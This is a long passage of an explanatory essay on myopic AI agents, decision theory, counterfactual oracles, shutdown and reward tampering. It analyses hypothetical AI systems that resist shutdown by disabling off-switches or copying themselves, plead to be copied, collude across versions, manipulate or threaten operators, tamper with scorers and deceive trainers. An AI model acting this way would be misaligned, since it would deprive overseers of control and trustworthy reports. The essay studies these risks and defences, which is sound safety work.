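Using a single $q$ assumes that pressing and refraining are equally good evidence. Without this assumption, the decision depends on how much the agent's choice changes its estimate of the chance that its predecessor pressed. If that estimate is $a$ after pressing and $b$ after refraining, the agent refrains when $a - b > 0.1$. An agent that is 99% sure its predecessor pressed, whatever it does itself, has $a = b = 0.99$, so it presses.

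The shift may be small in practice. Successive versions of a system answer different questions, and developers may have retrained it in between. An agent that already knows its own inclinations may learn nothing more from acting on them, which is a standard defence of EDT in similar cases. The agent may even be able to see what its predecessor did, because the 10 units are already missing. In that case, an EDT agent has nothing left to infer about its predecessor, so it presses.

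An updateless agent refrains even then, because it chooses a policy that its predecessors also follow, and an agent in its position gets 0 instead of −9 if that policy is to refrain. An FDT agent refrains if its predecessor ran the same decision procedure, but not if their choices are correlated for some other reason.

It is less clear what would correspond to the −10 in a real system. Xu and Hubinger suggest that the system's existence is at stake, since a system that fails to deceive its trainers may undergo a large update. Another candidate is deployment, which is unlikely for any one version but could be very valuable to it. Neither is strictly part of the current step's reward, so a one-step agent would care about them only if they changed that reward.

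### Whether training removes the motive

Many systems learn by policy gradients, which make an action more probable if it brought more reward than expected. When an agent in the button game acts, its predecessor has already chosen, so for any given history pressing earns 1 more than refraining. The updates therefore make pressing more probable.

A commenter on Xu and Hubinger's post concludes from this that policy-gradient training should teach reward-seeking agents to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, provided they meet sufficiently similar situations in training. In that game, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The commenter expects more collusion if developers select whole policies, for instance by training a population of systems and copying the best performers. Always pressing averages about −9 per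 step and always refraining averages 0, so this kind of selection favours agents that refrain. David Krueger and others have studied such effects experimentally.

Rubi and Johannes, writing about oracles that learn from historical data, hope that training will produce causal reasoners by default, because the outcomes in the data are the same whatever the oracle predicts. But a clever oracle that takes correlations into account would give the same answers on those data as a causal one. The two would differ only when there was something to gain from a deal. The clever oracle might then give a less accurate answer today because doing so is evidence that all its answers help one another. They think this is especially likely if it expects more questions before the outcome of the first is known.

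Training can therefore discourage deals that reduce reward in situations the system encounters while it is learning, but not deals that raise the current reward or deals made by a system that developers have stopped updating.

### Stamp collectors that trade across time

In another thought experiment, an AI collects stamps, and at the end of each day its developers reward it only for that day's stamps. Like the system that unlocks the door for its next version, today's collector can reason that if it tries to leave more stamps for tomorrow, yesterday's collector probably did the same for today.

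Say the effort uses up 1 stamp today and adds 3 tomorrow. If every collector makes the effort, each gains 2 stamps except the first, which loses 1 because it has no predecessor to benefit from. The first may still make the effort if it doesn't know it is first. Let $f$ be the probability it gives to being first, and suppose it is sure that any predecessor chose as it does. Its expected gain from the effort is then $3(1-f) - 1$ stamps, which is positive if $f$ is below two thirds.

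EDT agents make this trade, and so do FDT and UDT agents if the collectors share a decision procedure. A CDT agent does not, because it would lose a stamp and gain nothing in return.

A causal collector may still work for tomorrow if somebody gives it stamps today for doing so. A dealer might offer ten stamps now in return for a guarantee that money will reach an account tomorrow. If the collector has to set up the transfer before it receives the stamps, a one-step causal agent will do so because it raises today's reward. If the dealer hands over the stamps first and relies on a promise, the collector has no reason to keep it. An outsider who wanted the system copied could offer the same kind of deal.

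### Counterfactual mugging

In a counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it pays you $10,000 if it predicted that you would hand over $100 on tails. The coin has landed on tails, and the predictor asks for the $100. CDT recommends refusing, because paying only causes a loss. EDT also recommends refusing, because once you have seen tails, paying is no longer evidence that you will get the $10,000. UDT recommends paying, because before the toss a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. Xu and Hubinger expect FDT agents to pay too.

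Xu and Hubinger's version has two buttons. STOP ends the environment and gives the agent +1. DEFERENCE gives +10 to the agent of the previous step and −1 to the current agent. The current agent knows that it exists, so STOP seems better by 2. But its predecessor may have simulated it to decide whether it should exist. An agent that evaluates policies may then see deference as a condition of existing, and press DEFERENCE even though it already exists. Xu and Hubinger add that the predecessor might not need a simulation, because it could reason about which button its successor will press.

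The payoffs alone don't lead a one-step agent to this conclusion. If its utility is only its reward, existing with −1 is worse than not existing and getting 0. To prefer deference, the agent must either value its own existence or expect +10 from its successor. If every agent in a long row defers, each gets 10 − 1 = 9, except those at the ends.

However, a successor that can add to an earlier agent's reward has a causal effect on that reward, which the argument for indifference ruled out. Even a CDT agent might then press DEFERENCE. Let $s$ be the probability that its successor will defer if the environment continues. Deference is worth $10s - 1$, which is more than 1 if $s$ exceeds 0.2. But in a row of CDT agents with a known last member, every agent presses STOP. The last agent does so because nobody will repay it, so the one before it expects no repayment either, and the same reasoning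 applies to each earlier agent.

If the current reward is final before any successor acts, a CDT agent presses STOP, and so does an EDT agent that knows it is not in a simulation. Only agents that judge policies without taking their own existence for granted have a reason to defer. The practical worry is that a deployed system might defer to the goals of earlier versions because it thinks it would not otherwise exist, especially if partial deference means giving up little.

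### A deliberately limited decision theory

Xu and Hubinger trace most of these problems to agents being "too smart". They propose looking for what they call a dumb decision theory. An agent with such a theory should:

1. always defect against copies of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, and always take both boxes in Newcomb's problem;
2. always try to cheat on acausal deals, by pretending to accept them and then backing out;
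3. never reason about which of several agents it might be, because it always thinks it knows who it is;
4. never pay in a counterfactual mugging;
5. never turn itself into an agent that breaks these rules, and never create one.

By their account, CDT meets the requirements about defection, cheating and muggings, and may meet the one about knowing who it is. It fails the last requirement because a CDT agent can expect to do better by rewriting itself to accept such deals.

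Critics of CDT regard its requirement that an agent defect against its own copy as the theory's clearest mistake. In one example, two identical deterministic programs receive identical inputs, and each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. They must make the same choice, so each gets $1,000,000 if they cooperate and $1,000 if they defect, yet CDT recommends defecting. This is a serious objection to CDT as an account of rational choice, but here the designers want an agent that can't cooperate with its copies.

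One commenter felt "a sense of doom" about controlling ever more capable AI systems by keeping them dumb in selected ways. A respondent replied that such an agent may simply be a different kind of agent, which could think that agents that trade acausally were giving up utility for nothing. The respondent conceded that an updateless agent would get more utility in the decision problems that actually arise.

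Requiring the agent to cheat also has a drawback. An agent that pretends to accept a deal and then backs out is deceiving its partner, which may be a person rather than another machine.

### Not knowing which step it is in

A CDT agent may not know which step it is in. Xu and Hubinger change the button game so that the agent has this uncertainty and pressing takes 10 units from every agent after step 1,000 instead of from the next agent. If the agent gives a probability of $u$ to being past step 1,000, pressing is worth $1 - 10u$ and refraining is worth 0, so it refrains if $u$ is above 10%. If it thinks it is equally likely to be at any of the first $N$ steps, it refrains once $N$ exceeds 1,111.

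Whether a CDT agent refrains from pressing depends on whether a late agent's press lowers its own reward. If a press at step 1,500 takes 10 units from every agent after step 1,000, including the one that pressed, then the press causes that agent's own loss. Pressing gives an early agent a net gain of 1 and a late agent a net loss of 9, so a CDT agent refrains if its probability of being late is above 10%.

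Suppose that only presses up to step 1,000 do any damage. An early agent loses nothing by pressing, and a late agent can't change its penalty, which the earlier agents have already determined. A CDT agent therefore presses for any value of $u$. An EDT agent may still refrain, because its choice is evidence of what the earlier agents did. If the penalties add up and the agent is certain that all 1,000 earlier agents chose as it does, it refrains when $u$ exceeds 1 in 10,000.

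In the causal version, the agent cares only about its own current reward. But if it is actually at step 5, its mistake about its position makes it give up 1 unit and spare everybody after step 1,000. To an observer, this would look like concern for distant successors. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, which proposes another kind of causal theory, also gives this kind of uncertainty as a reason that limiting an agent's planning horizon is not enough.

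One remedy is to tell the agent where it is. Stuart Armstrong suggested telling an oracle that it is the one in this box, at this time, answering this question, and that it should behave as if this were true even if it isn't. An objector asked what makes "this box" special, since a distant superintelligence could simulate the oracle together with its box, its question and the instruction. Designers could instead make the oracle assign zero probability to being in a simulation, but they would have to build this in beforehand, because adding a sentence to the question doesn't give a trained system that prior.

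A commenter on Xu and Hubinger's list made the related point that an agent that always thinks it knows who it is may be quite certain that it is in a simulation. The agent needs the much more specific belief that humans created it and that no other intelligence arranged for those humans to exist. The commenter doubted that anyone can yet shape an AI's beliefs so precisely.

Xu and Hubinger also mention BoMAI, Cohen and colleagues' boxed agent, which plans with only its most probable model of the world. It would therefore ignore a small chance of being in a simulation, but if the simulation were its most probable hypothesis, it would plan as if that were certain.

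### When uncertainty about identity changes a causal choice

Some people argue that a CDT agent will take one box in Newcomb's problem if it thinks it might be the simulation the predictor uses for its forecast. Whether it will depends on whose money the agent cares about. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it is the simulation, and both versions care only about what the real one receives. If the agent is 99% sure that the other version takes one box, the expected payoff is $995,005 for taking one box and $495,505 for taking both. The advantage is causal because, if the agent is the simulation, its choice to take one box leads the predictor to fill the box.

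The simulation gets no money whatever it does, so if each version cares only about its own money, only the chance of being the real chooser matters. Taking both boxes is then better by $500 on average, half the usual $1,000. A one-step agent that values only its own instance's reward is in the same position, so it takes both boxes even if it doesn't know which instance it is. If it instead values the number on a particular scoring machine, regardless of which instance supplied the answer, a simulated instance may have a causal reason to help the real one.

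Xu and Hubinger show how selfish agents can come to cooperate when it is uncertain whose action will count as whose. Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma with the following rewards, Alice's first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alice defects** | 2, −1 | −1, −1 |

With these numbers, defecting is better against a cooperator and no worse against a defector. In the standard game, it is strictly better against both. Now add a 50% chance that the environment swaps the actions, so that Alice is rewarded as if she had done what Bob tried to do, and vice versa. Each player's expected reward becomes the average of the two numbers in the cell:

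| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Alice defects** | 0.5, 0.5 | −1, −1 |

Cooperating is now better for Alice by 0.5 if Bob cooperates and by 1.5 if he defects, even if their choices are uncorrelated. Half of the time, her attempt to defect counts as Bob's defection against her, so it directly lowers her own reward. A CDT agent therefore cooperates.

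Alice can do better by cooperating even if the swap is less than 50% likely. Let $s$ be its probability. If Bob cooperates, defecting is worth $2(1-s) - s = 2 - 3s$ to Alice and cooperating is worth 1, so she does better by cooperating if $s$ exceeds one third. If Bob defects, she does better by cooperating for any positive $s$.

If each player's choice always counts as that player's own action, a selfish causal player has no reason to cooperate, even if she is unsure whether she is Alice or Bob. The swap gives her a reason because it sends the consequences of her choice back to her. A faulty scoring system that sometimes credited one instance with its neighbour's answer would similarly give one-step agents a reason to care about their neighbours' answers.

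### When one oracle draws in another

An oracle that doesn't use CDT can also draw a CDT oracle into a harmful arrangement. Armstrong describes two counterfactual oracles, A (which uses CDT) and B (which uses FDT), that know each other's code. Each can give an honest answer or a manipulative one. If people read B's manipulative answer, they build a dangerous AI that makes A's manipulative answer score highest. A's manipulative answer does the same for B.

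Each oracle earns a reward only when an erasure hides its own answer. If the erasures are independent and each has a probability of 1%, people have read B's answer in 99% of the cases where A can earn a reward. If B has committed to the manipulative answer, A can work out that the dangerous AI will control A's score in nearly all of those cases. A then does best by giving its own manipulative answer, and it does so for purely causal reasons.

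A has no interest in B's success. The argument for indifference fails here because another system can affect A's reward before it is final. In the earlier example of a share price three months ahead, any oracle that answers during those three months could affect A's reward as B does here.

Armstrong's remedy combines FDT with CDT. The agent first works out what the world would be like if it and everything that copies or predicts it gave a fixed default answer. It then holds that world constant and uses CDT to choose its best answer. B can no longer gain by making commitments to influence A, so it has no reason to manipulate, and A's best reply is honest.

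The agent still has to recognise when B only pretends that its answer is fixed, or when an earlier agent built B to be inflexible for this purpose. Armstrong doesn't recommend the theory for general use. An agent that used it would defect against copies of itself and try to design successors that didn't use it. The theory also assumes that the agent knows its position.

Another of his remedies changes the oracle's reward instead of its reasoning. The operators reward an oracle only if its answer and those of all overlapping oracles are hidden, so no oracle earns a reward in a case where someone has read a manipulative answer. If two answers were each hidden independently 1% of the time, both would be hidden in only 1 case in 10,000, so a single erasure that hides both would be more practical. The operators would also have to know about every relevant oracle, including those that other people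 run.

Armstrong also considers a longer chain. A future AI could reward an oracle whose forecast period extends into the AI's time, in return for a message that gets the AI built sooner. An earlier oracle whose forecast period reaches that new date could then help get the AI built earlier still. The oracles need only reason causally, but the future AI must be willing to reward help it has already received.

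If no forecast period spans a certain date, the relay can't pass that date. Earlier oracles are then safe from it, as long as no such AI appears before that date for other reasons. Very short forecasts also help, because the AI would have to appear and take control within minutes.

### Oracles that predict one another

Oracles can affect each other's answers without making deals or caring about one another. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will read its own forecast, but it accounts for people reading the other's.

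The invented company in the counterfactual-oracle experiment has an ordinary profit of 6, but if somebody publishes a prediction $x$, its profit becomes $4.2 + 0.6x$. A single counterfactual oracle predicts 6. Suppose there are two oracles, and each treats the other's forecast as the only published one. If the second oracle is going to publish 6, the first should predict 7.8. The second should then predict 8.88, the first 9.528, and so on towards 10.5. At 10.5, each forecast is correct given the other, which is the self-confirming prediction that hiding the answers was supposed to avoid.

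A fixed point is a prediction that stays correct when people act on it. Some questions have several fixed points, and nothing in this process makes the oracles settle on the one that is best for people.

A single oracle can produce a similar chain. Suppose it predicts what would happen if it did not exist. The question is evidence that people want an oracle's answer, so it predicts that they will build another oracle and ask that one. The second would reason in the same way about a third. The answers come back down the chain until they reach a fixed point, which the first oracle prints. Each oracle predicts the next one's answer as part of the world, and none of them tries to help another.

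CDT and one-step rewards don't prevent this, because the oracles don't choose answers for their effects on other oracles. Even a dangerous message could be a fixed point. For example, one oracle might forecast share prices and another crop yields, with both sets of numbers encoding the same dangerous AI. Each oracle correctly predicts that people will decode the other's numbers and build the AI, and that the AI will then make the oracle's own forecast come true.

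Rubi and Johannes conclude that each oracle would have to predict a world in which oracles do not and cannot exist, and they know of no way to train an oracle to do this. Such a world might also differ so much from ours that some of the predictions would not be useful. Another proposal is for an oracle to assume that its own algorithm outputs nothing wherever it runs, including inside other systems' predictions of it. This would break the loop if someone could specify which computations count as the same algorithm. A commenter suggested having oracles predict as if nobody could ever read any oracle's answer, so there would be no reason to expect replacements.

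Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* (2026) proposes using a chain of predictions to get long-range forecasts from a model that cares only about results people can check soon after it answers. At each step, the model predicts what it will predict at the next step, and that next prediction determines its reward. Only the last prediction is scored against the real outcome.

This arrangement gives a one-step causal agent a reason to care about its immediate successor, because the successor's answer affects the agent's current reward. The agent would gain by leaving its successor a note that made their two predictions agree, if it could. It might also have a reason to keep the successor running until the successor had answered, depending on what reward the developers give when no further prediction arrives.

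## The objection that the step and its reward must be defined first

The button and stamp examples assume that each agent cares only about the reward of its own step. Trazzi's remaining doubt was about this assumption. A laboratory may shut its oracle down after every answer, but that does not determine what the oracle values. If the oracle's utility also depends on what happens after the step, the argument for indifference does not apply, however reliable the shutdown is.

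Shutdown helps make the current reward final before any successor can affect it, but it can't limit the agent's utility to that reward.

### Two agents that separate shutdown from preference

Suppose the operators erase an agent after every answer, and its utility is the number of trees alive in a hundred years. A plain answer would lead to 10 extra trees. If the agent instead uses half of its answer to plead for someone to copy it to an outside computer, the useful half would lead to 5 extra trees. The plea has a 2% chance of working, and the copy would plant 1,000 trees. The answer with the plea therefore leads to an expected 5 + 20 = 25 trees, compared with 10 for the plain answer, so the agent includes the plea.

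Erasure gives this agent no reason to hold back, because it has only one answer in which to act and can't wait for a better opportunity. Its successors are ideal allies because they run the same code and so have the same goal. Wiping their memory doesn't change this, since each can work out the same plan from scratch.

As Trazzi noted, a complete reset may leave the system unaware that a shutdown is coming. It won't plan to avoid the shutdown then, but it could start planning as soon as it found out. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) remark that a sufficiently advanced agent in a sealed room would infer that an outside world exists without ever observing it. The agent could probably also guess its operators' routine, for instance from a question that mentions yesterday's oracle.

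Suppose another agent runs for ten years without a reset, and at every step its utility is that step's reward. It remembers last year's mistakes and avoids them when this raises the current reward. One day it learns that the operators will switch it off permanently that evening, after its reward arrives. If it reasons causally, it gives the same answer as on any other day. So an agent can be a one-step agent without erasure, and a tree-counting agent still isn't one after erasure.

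### Shutdown as an indirect instruction

The commenter who called the shutdowns over-engineering took them to be another way of telling the system to maximise this step's reward. There is a case in which this is exactly right. Suppose an agent's utility is the sum of all the rewards it receives itself. Let $S(a)$ be the probability that it survives the shutdown if it chooses act $a$, and let $V$ be the total reward it expects afterwards if it survives. Its expected utility is

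$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid do(a)] + S(a) \times V.$$

If the shutdown is certain whatever the agent does, $S(a)$ is zero for every act. The agent then ranks acts by their current reward alone, as if the designers had written the limit into its reward function.

The equivalence ends once the agent can influence its own survival. If each reward is at most 1 and survival would bring 10,000 further steps at full reward, an agent that sums its rewards values a 1 in 10,000 chance of survival as much as full reward now. An agent with a one-step utility has no $V$ in its formula, so it gives that chance no value. The indirect instruction therefore works only on an agent that can't resist shutdown, and it gives any agent that can resist a reason to do so. It doesn't work on the tree-counting agent, because that agent's utility isn't a sum of its own rewards.

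A limit inside the agent's utility can be something other than a one-step reward. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is the whole course of events up to shutdown. Such an agent might prefer a ten-step life with 50 discoveries to a ten-step life with 40, but have no preference between either of these and a three-step life. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It can care about its later steps without caring how many there will be. This neutrality is again part of the agent's preferences and doesn't depend on a rule about when people press the button.

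Another proposal is a shutdown timer, a reward function that favours fetching coffee until a deadline and being off after it. Critics pointed out that such an agent would still resist being switched off before the deadline. It would also have a strong incentive to keep some control over the world afterwards, in case it had not shut down. A one-step agent has no preference about what happens after its step, so it has no reason to check whether it has shut down.

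### What the definition has to settle

On Monday, an oracle forecasts a share price three months ahead, and a program will compare the forecast with the actual price. The phrase "the reward for the current step" leaves four things open:

1. When the step ends. It could end when the oracle prints its answer, when the program computes the score, or when the computer records it.
2. Which signal counts. The oracle might value the accuracy of its forecast, the score the program sends, or the number in the computer's memory.
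3. Who produces the signal. It could be the program the laboratory installed, a human rater, or whoever controls the scoring machine in three months.
4. Which instance receives it. The instance that answered on Monday may no longer be running when the score arrives, and another may be running in its place.

Each choice affects whether the oracle has a reason to care about its successors. If it values the number in memory, it might gain from a later system that could rewrite that number. If it values whatever reward arrives at its machine, as Orseau's slot-centred agents do with their slots, it has a reason to care which system is running there in three months. The argument for indifference applies once all four points are settled so that nothing a successor does can affect the reward.

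### Two meanings of "episode"

The end of the step is hard to locate, because the unit that designers call a step may not be the unit over which training rewards the model. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, distinguishes two concepts of an episode. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, at the end of which the designers give a reward. The incentivised episode is the period over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimise.

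If training starts on 1 January and ends on 1 July, the incentivised episode can't be longer than six months, because no update to the model depended on later consequences. It may be much shorter. Finding its length requires looking closely at the training process, and Carlsmith thinks experiments matter too.

In language models, the incentivised episode can be longer than the intuitive one. A designer might call the prediction of one token (a word or piece of a word) an episode, but the usual architecture lets the computation for one token help with later ones, and training rewards the model for using it that way.

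The choice of learning algorithm can have the same effect. Carlsmith describes a game in which each day's agent either takes 1 unit of reward for itself or gives 10 units to the next day's agent. In experiments by Krueger and others, agents trained by simple policy gradients learned to take the unit. Some agents trained by Q-learning learned to give almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignored the next day's reward. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it. An agent that gives on most days has also received a gift from the day before on most of the days it gives, and the algorithm counts that gift towards the value of giving.

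Selecting whole agents favours refraining in the button game, and it can also lengthen the incentivised episode. Suppose designers train 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keep the one that does best in the last game. This favours an agent that sacrifices points in early games to do better at the end, even if the designers think of each game as a separate episode.

Neither concept describes what the trained model values. In Carlsmith's example, a model receives its reward for gold coins after ten minutes. It might come to want coins within ten minutes or coins over all time, and both goals could earn the same reward. The incentivised episode would last ten minutes either way, but only the first goal would limit the model's utility to that period. A definition of the one-step agent therefore has to refer to the agent's own utility. The length of a game, or of the period rewarded in training,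 is at most evidence about that utility.

### What a long step permits

Even a correct one-step utility can give an agent strong reasons to survive if the step is long. Suppose an agent has 50 weeks to design a bridge and receives a single reward of 1 at the end if it succeeds. Each week there is a 1% chance that someone switches it off, so its chance of lasting all 50 weeks is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60.5%. If it is otherwise certain to succeed, it would accept a smaller reward, down to about 0.605, in exchange for removing the risk. The discount factor is irrelevant here because the only reward belongs to the current step.

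"You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" is Stuart Russell's summary of why most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. The same reason applies within a single step as much as over a lifetime. *The shutdown problem* mentions ways an agent could avoid shutdown, such as disabling its off-switch, blocking access to its power source and copying itself to new servers. A one-step agent with 50 weeks left in its step could have reason to use any of them.

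Copies are useful as backups. If each instance has a 10% chance of failing before the reward arrives, and any instance could finish the design, two independent backups reduce the chance of total failure to 0.1%. Copies can also share the work. The agent can use them in both ways without valuing their future, just as it would use extra computers.

Whether the copies cooperate depends on which instance counts as receiving the reward. If every copy values the one reward the laboratory will give for the bridge, they all have a reason to cooperate until it arrives, but if each copy values only the reward it receives itself, a copy that expects nothing has no reason to help.

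An agent that finishes early may still have a motive to gather resources. If it is 99% sure that the design will pass and has half a year left, more computing power for checking might raise this to 99.9%. The agent will get the extra computers if it can do so without lowering its reward, however small the improvement.

The problem is worse when the step has no fixed end. Suppose an agent receives 1 unit of reward an hour until the operator declares the step over. The agent gains by delaying the end of the step, and if it can do so indefinitely, it behaves like a long-run agent even though its utility covers only one step. Giving a fixed reward on completion instead removes the incentive to delay.

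A fixed deadline only helps if the agent can't change the clock. Someone who asked online why designers couldn't put a time limit into the utility function thought the problem might be how to measure time in a way the agent can't hack before the deadline. Designers could keep steps as short as possible, but they can't reward the agent for a forecast or a bridge until there is something to score.

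### A sealed room around the episode

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter tried to settle these questions partly through the design of their agent's setup. The agent, BoMAI, shares a sealed room with its operator, and the room has one door. At each timestep, BoMAI prints a text of limited length on a screen, and the operator types back a text and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator is there so that BoMAI can do tasks that no program can score, such as proposing a research plan. For simple tasks, an automatic scorer could replace the operator.

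The door stays locked during an episode. If the operator presses the button to open it, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for every remaining timestep. Episodes also have a time limit, and each new one begins only when an operator starts it. The computer has no outside connection and runs an operating system that has been mathematically proved correct. The room must block every known way for information to get out, which Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford.

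This arrangement specifies when the episode ends, who gives the reward and which computer receives it. During the episode, BoMAI still has the motives that a long step allows. If the door opened with 20 timesteps left, BoMAI could lose up to 20 units of reward, so it has a reason to keep the operator in the room until the time runs out.

BoMAI should have no reason to shape the world outside its room, and this depends on both its formula and the room. The formula counts only the current episode's rewards, which is the limit Trazzi asked for. The room is meant to stop outside events from affecting those rewards.

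Cohen and colleagues raise two problems with their own argument. BoMAI has to learn how its world works, so at first it may not have learned that outside events cannot increase its reward. The rewards are also less final than they look, because they are "set in silicon, a famously mutable substrate". BoMAI might consider whether it could trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that would change a memory cell on its computer.

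If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, BoMAI can't tell from its experience whether its reward is the number the operator gives or the number the computer stores. If it believed its reward was the stored number, it would have an ordinary causal reason to create a successor that could come back and change that number. The paper concludes that good properties of a causal diagram don't guarantee that an agent in that situation behaves well.

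### What the theorem about the room proves

The remedy is to bias BoMAI towards the harmless hypothesis. BoMAI considers many world-models, which are programs that predict observations and rewards from actions, and it plans with the most probable one. Each program has a small memory for use during an episode and an unlimited memory for use only between episodes. A program in which BoMAI's actions change the outside world, and the outside world then changes the current reward, has to track the outside world during the episode, so it should need more of the small memory.

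BoMAI initially gives less weight to programs that use more of this memory. Each extra cell multiplies a program's weight by a number β between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, a program that needs 20 more cells than another starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. In the 2019 version, Cohen and colleagues counted only the cells. The 2021 version also counts a program's internal states, because doubling their number has the same effect as adding one cell.

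The authors call a world-model benign if the reward it predicts doesn't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in the same episode have caused. The theorem relies on two main assumptions:

1. The true world-model is among those BoMAI considers, and the true behaviour of its human mentor is among the behaviours it considers.
2. Any world-model that predicts accurately enough and isn't benign needs more of the restricted memory than the true one.

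The proof is by contradiction. BoMAI's most probable model eventually becomes arbitrarily accurate along the course of action BoMAI follows. If β is small enough, the model also eventually uses no more of the restricted memory than the true model, with probability close to 1. If such a model were not benign, then by the second assumption it would need more memory than the true model, a contradiction. So BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches zero.

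A further theorem shows that, in the long run, BoMAI earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. The mentor chooses BoMAI's actions in some episodes, and BoMAI learns from the results. BoMAI asks for this help more often when it expects to learn more, and the probability that it asks falls towards zero over time.

The safety theorem doesn't specify how many episodes must pass before BoMAI uses only benign models. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that, during this period, BoMAI will soon learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, probably well before it has learned enough about the outside world to plan anything elaborate there. If the true model needs a lot of restricted memory, a stricter memory penalty (a smaller β) gives it very little weight at the start, so BoMAI may take longer to find it.

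The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, and there is little evidence for it. For ten simulated tasks on a public leaderboard, the paper compares the size of each environment with the width of the smallest neural network that performed above the median. Larger environments generally went with wider networks. But two environments of the same size, 24 dimensions, had networks 400 and 1,600 units wide, so size is not the only influence. The paper calls this evidence preliminary and suggests a closer test that would compare an environment with a second one that contains it.

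The theorem also allows BoMAI to deceive the operator during the episode, because a convincing answer earns as much reward as a correct one. "Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" treats this as a problem that people can work on safely by trial and error. Operators could ask for a proposal in one episode and for the best argument against it in the next. A variant of BoMAI puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens before they finish.

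BoMAI might also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. BoMAI's designers reply that it can act outside only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving. This assumes that the operator recognises which of their later actions would carry out the threat.

### Tampering before the step is over

An agent can tamper with its reward even if the step is very short. If it values the recorded score, it gains by corrupting the scorer, even if it does not care about later steps. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of an agent that maximises its overseer's approval and so has an incentive to alter the overseer's brain chemistry.

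Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, express the problem in a formula. Let $\delta(s,a)$ be the approval that an overseer honestly gives to action $a$ in state $s$. Let $c$ be the amount by which the next state distorts whatever score the agent receives. An ordinary learning algorithm with γ = 0 favours the action that maximises

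$$\delta(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[c \mid s, a].$$

Suppose the overseer gives 0.8 for writing a report and 0.1 for pressing a hidden button, and the button adds 5 to any score. Writing earns 0.8 and pressing earns 5.1, so the algorithm trains the agent to press the button. Setting the discount factor to zero removes later rewards from the calculation, but the extra 5 points remain because they are part of the current step's reward.

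Decoupled approval separates the action the agent takes from the action the overseer judges. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and submits the other to the overseer as a query. The algorithm then raises or lowers the probability of the queried action according to the overseer's score, and does not use the action the agent carried out.

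If the agent currently presses the button 20% of the time, the button adds 1 on average to the score of every query:

| | Score under ordinary learning | Average score under decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Write the report | 0.8 | 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 |
| Press the button | 0.1 + 5 = 5.1 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 |

Writing now scores 0.7 more than pressing, which is exactly the difference in honest approval. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update is the same as if there had been no distortion. They also tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D environment built to study tampering. Agents trained with standard algorithms tampered there, whereas the decoupled agents did not and still performed well. A program that gave accurate judgements supplied the approval in these experiments, so they didn't test how well a human overseer would do.

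The proof assumes that tampering changes the score of every query by the same amount. If the button instead added 5 only to the query "press the button", that query would average 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 and beat writing at 0.8. With these numbers, training would encourage pressing whenever the agent already pressed more than 14% of the time. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because no algorithm can learn from scores that tampering may distort in any way. The proof also requires the overseer to know enough to prefer the actions that are better in the long run.

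Decoupling changes what training reinforces, but it doesn't make an agent that already values the recorded score stop valuing it. In the example with the button that adds 5 to every query, an agent that presses with probability $p$ receives an average score of $0.8 + 4.3p$. If the agent wants a high average, it does best to press every time. Decoupled training steers the agent away from pressing because it gives that action no credit for the extra points. Designers who use the method are in effect deciding that approval of the query is the signal that counts, and they still need the trained agent to share that view.

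### The price of separating the act from the judgement

*Open Problems with Myopia* argues that perfect decoupling is impossible, because an overseer has to learn something about a proposed action to judge it, and any information changes the overseer's state of mind. In practice, decoupling can only mean presenting the information in a less coercive form.

The post adapts an example from the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an agent plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. If the overseer reads the novel before judging the plan, the propaganda may persuade them to approve the plan. If they see only a summary, the propaganda can't sway them, but they are less able to predict how the novel will affect its readers.

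If the overseer rejected every plan they didn't fully understand, the agent could take only actions whose benefits are immediate and easy to explain, and it would compete poorly with agents under looser supervision. How much usefulness the agent loses through decoupling therefore depends on how much the overseer can safely learn about an action.

### A one-step utility for any behaviour

If we define when the step ends but not the utility, calling an agent a one-step agent doesn't rule out any behaviour, because some one-step utility function fits any sequence of actions. We can construct one by recording what the agent does at each step and assigning that action a utility of 1 and every other action 0, so that the agent maximises its utility at each step without looking ahead.

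This construction works even for an agent that saves money for ten years, rents a server and copies itself there. The agent gets a utility of 1 for each deposit, for renting the server and for making the copy. The argument for indifference is still valid, but it applies to acts with equal utility, and here copying brings 1 while every alternative brings 0. The same construction fits an agent in the button game whose only goal at every step is to refrain. That agent behaves exactly like one that gives up 1 unit to spare its successor.

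*Open Problems with Myopia* concludes that knowing an agent is short-sighted is never enough to guarantee that it is safe. An agent whose goal at each step is to do well under the training procedure is a more realistic danger than the artificial utility function. Such an agent could be short-sighted and perform well in training but still be unsafe. Xu and Hubinger think such an agent is unlikely in practice, because its goal is more complicated than most reasonable training objectives and they see no path of gradual improvements in training that would lead to it.

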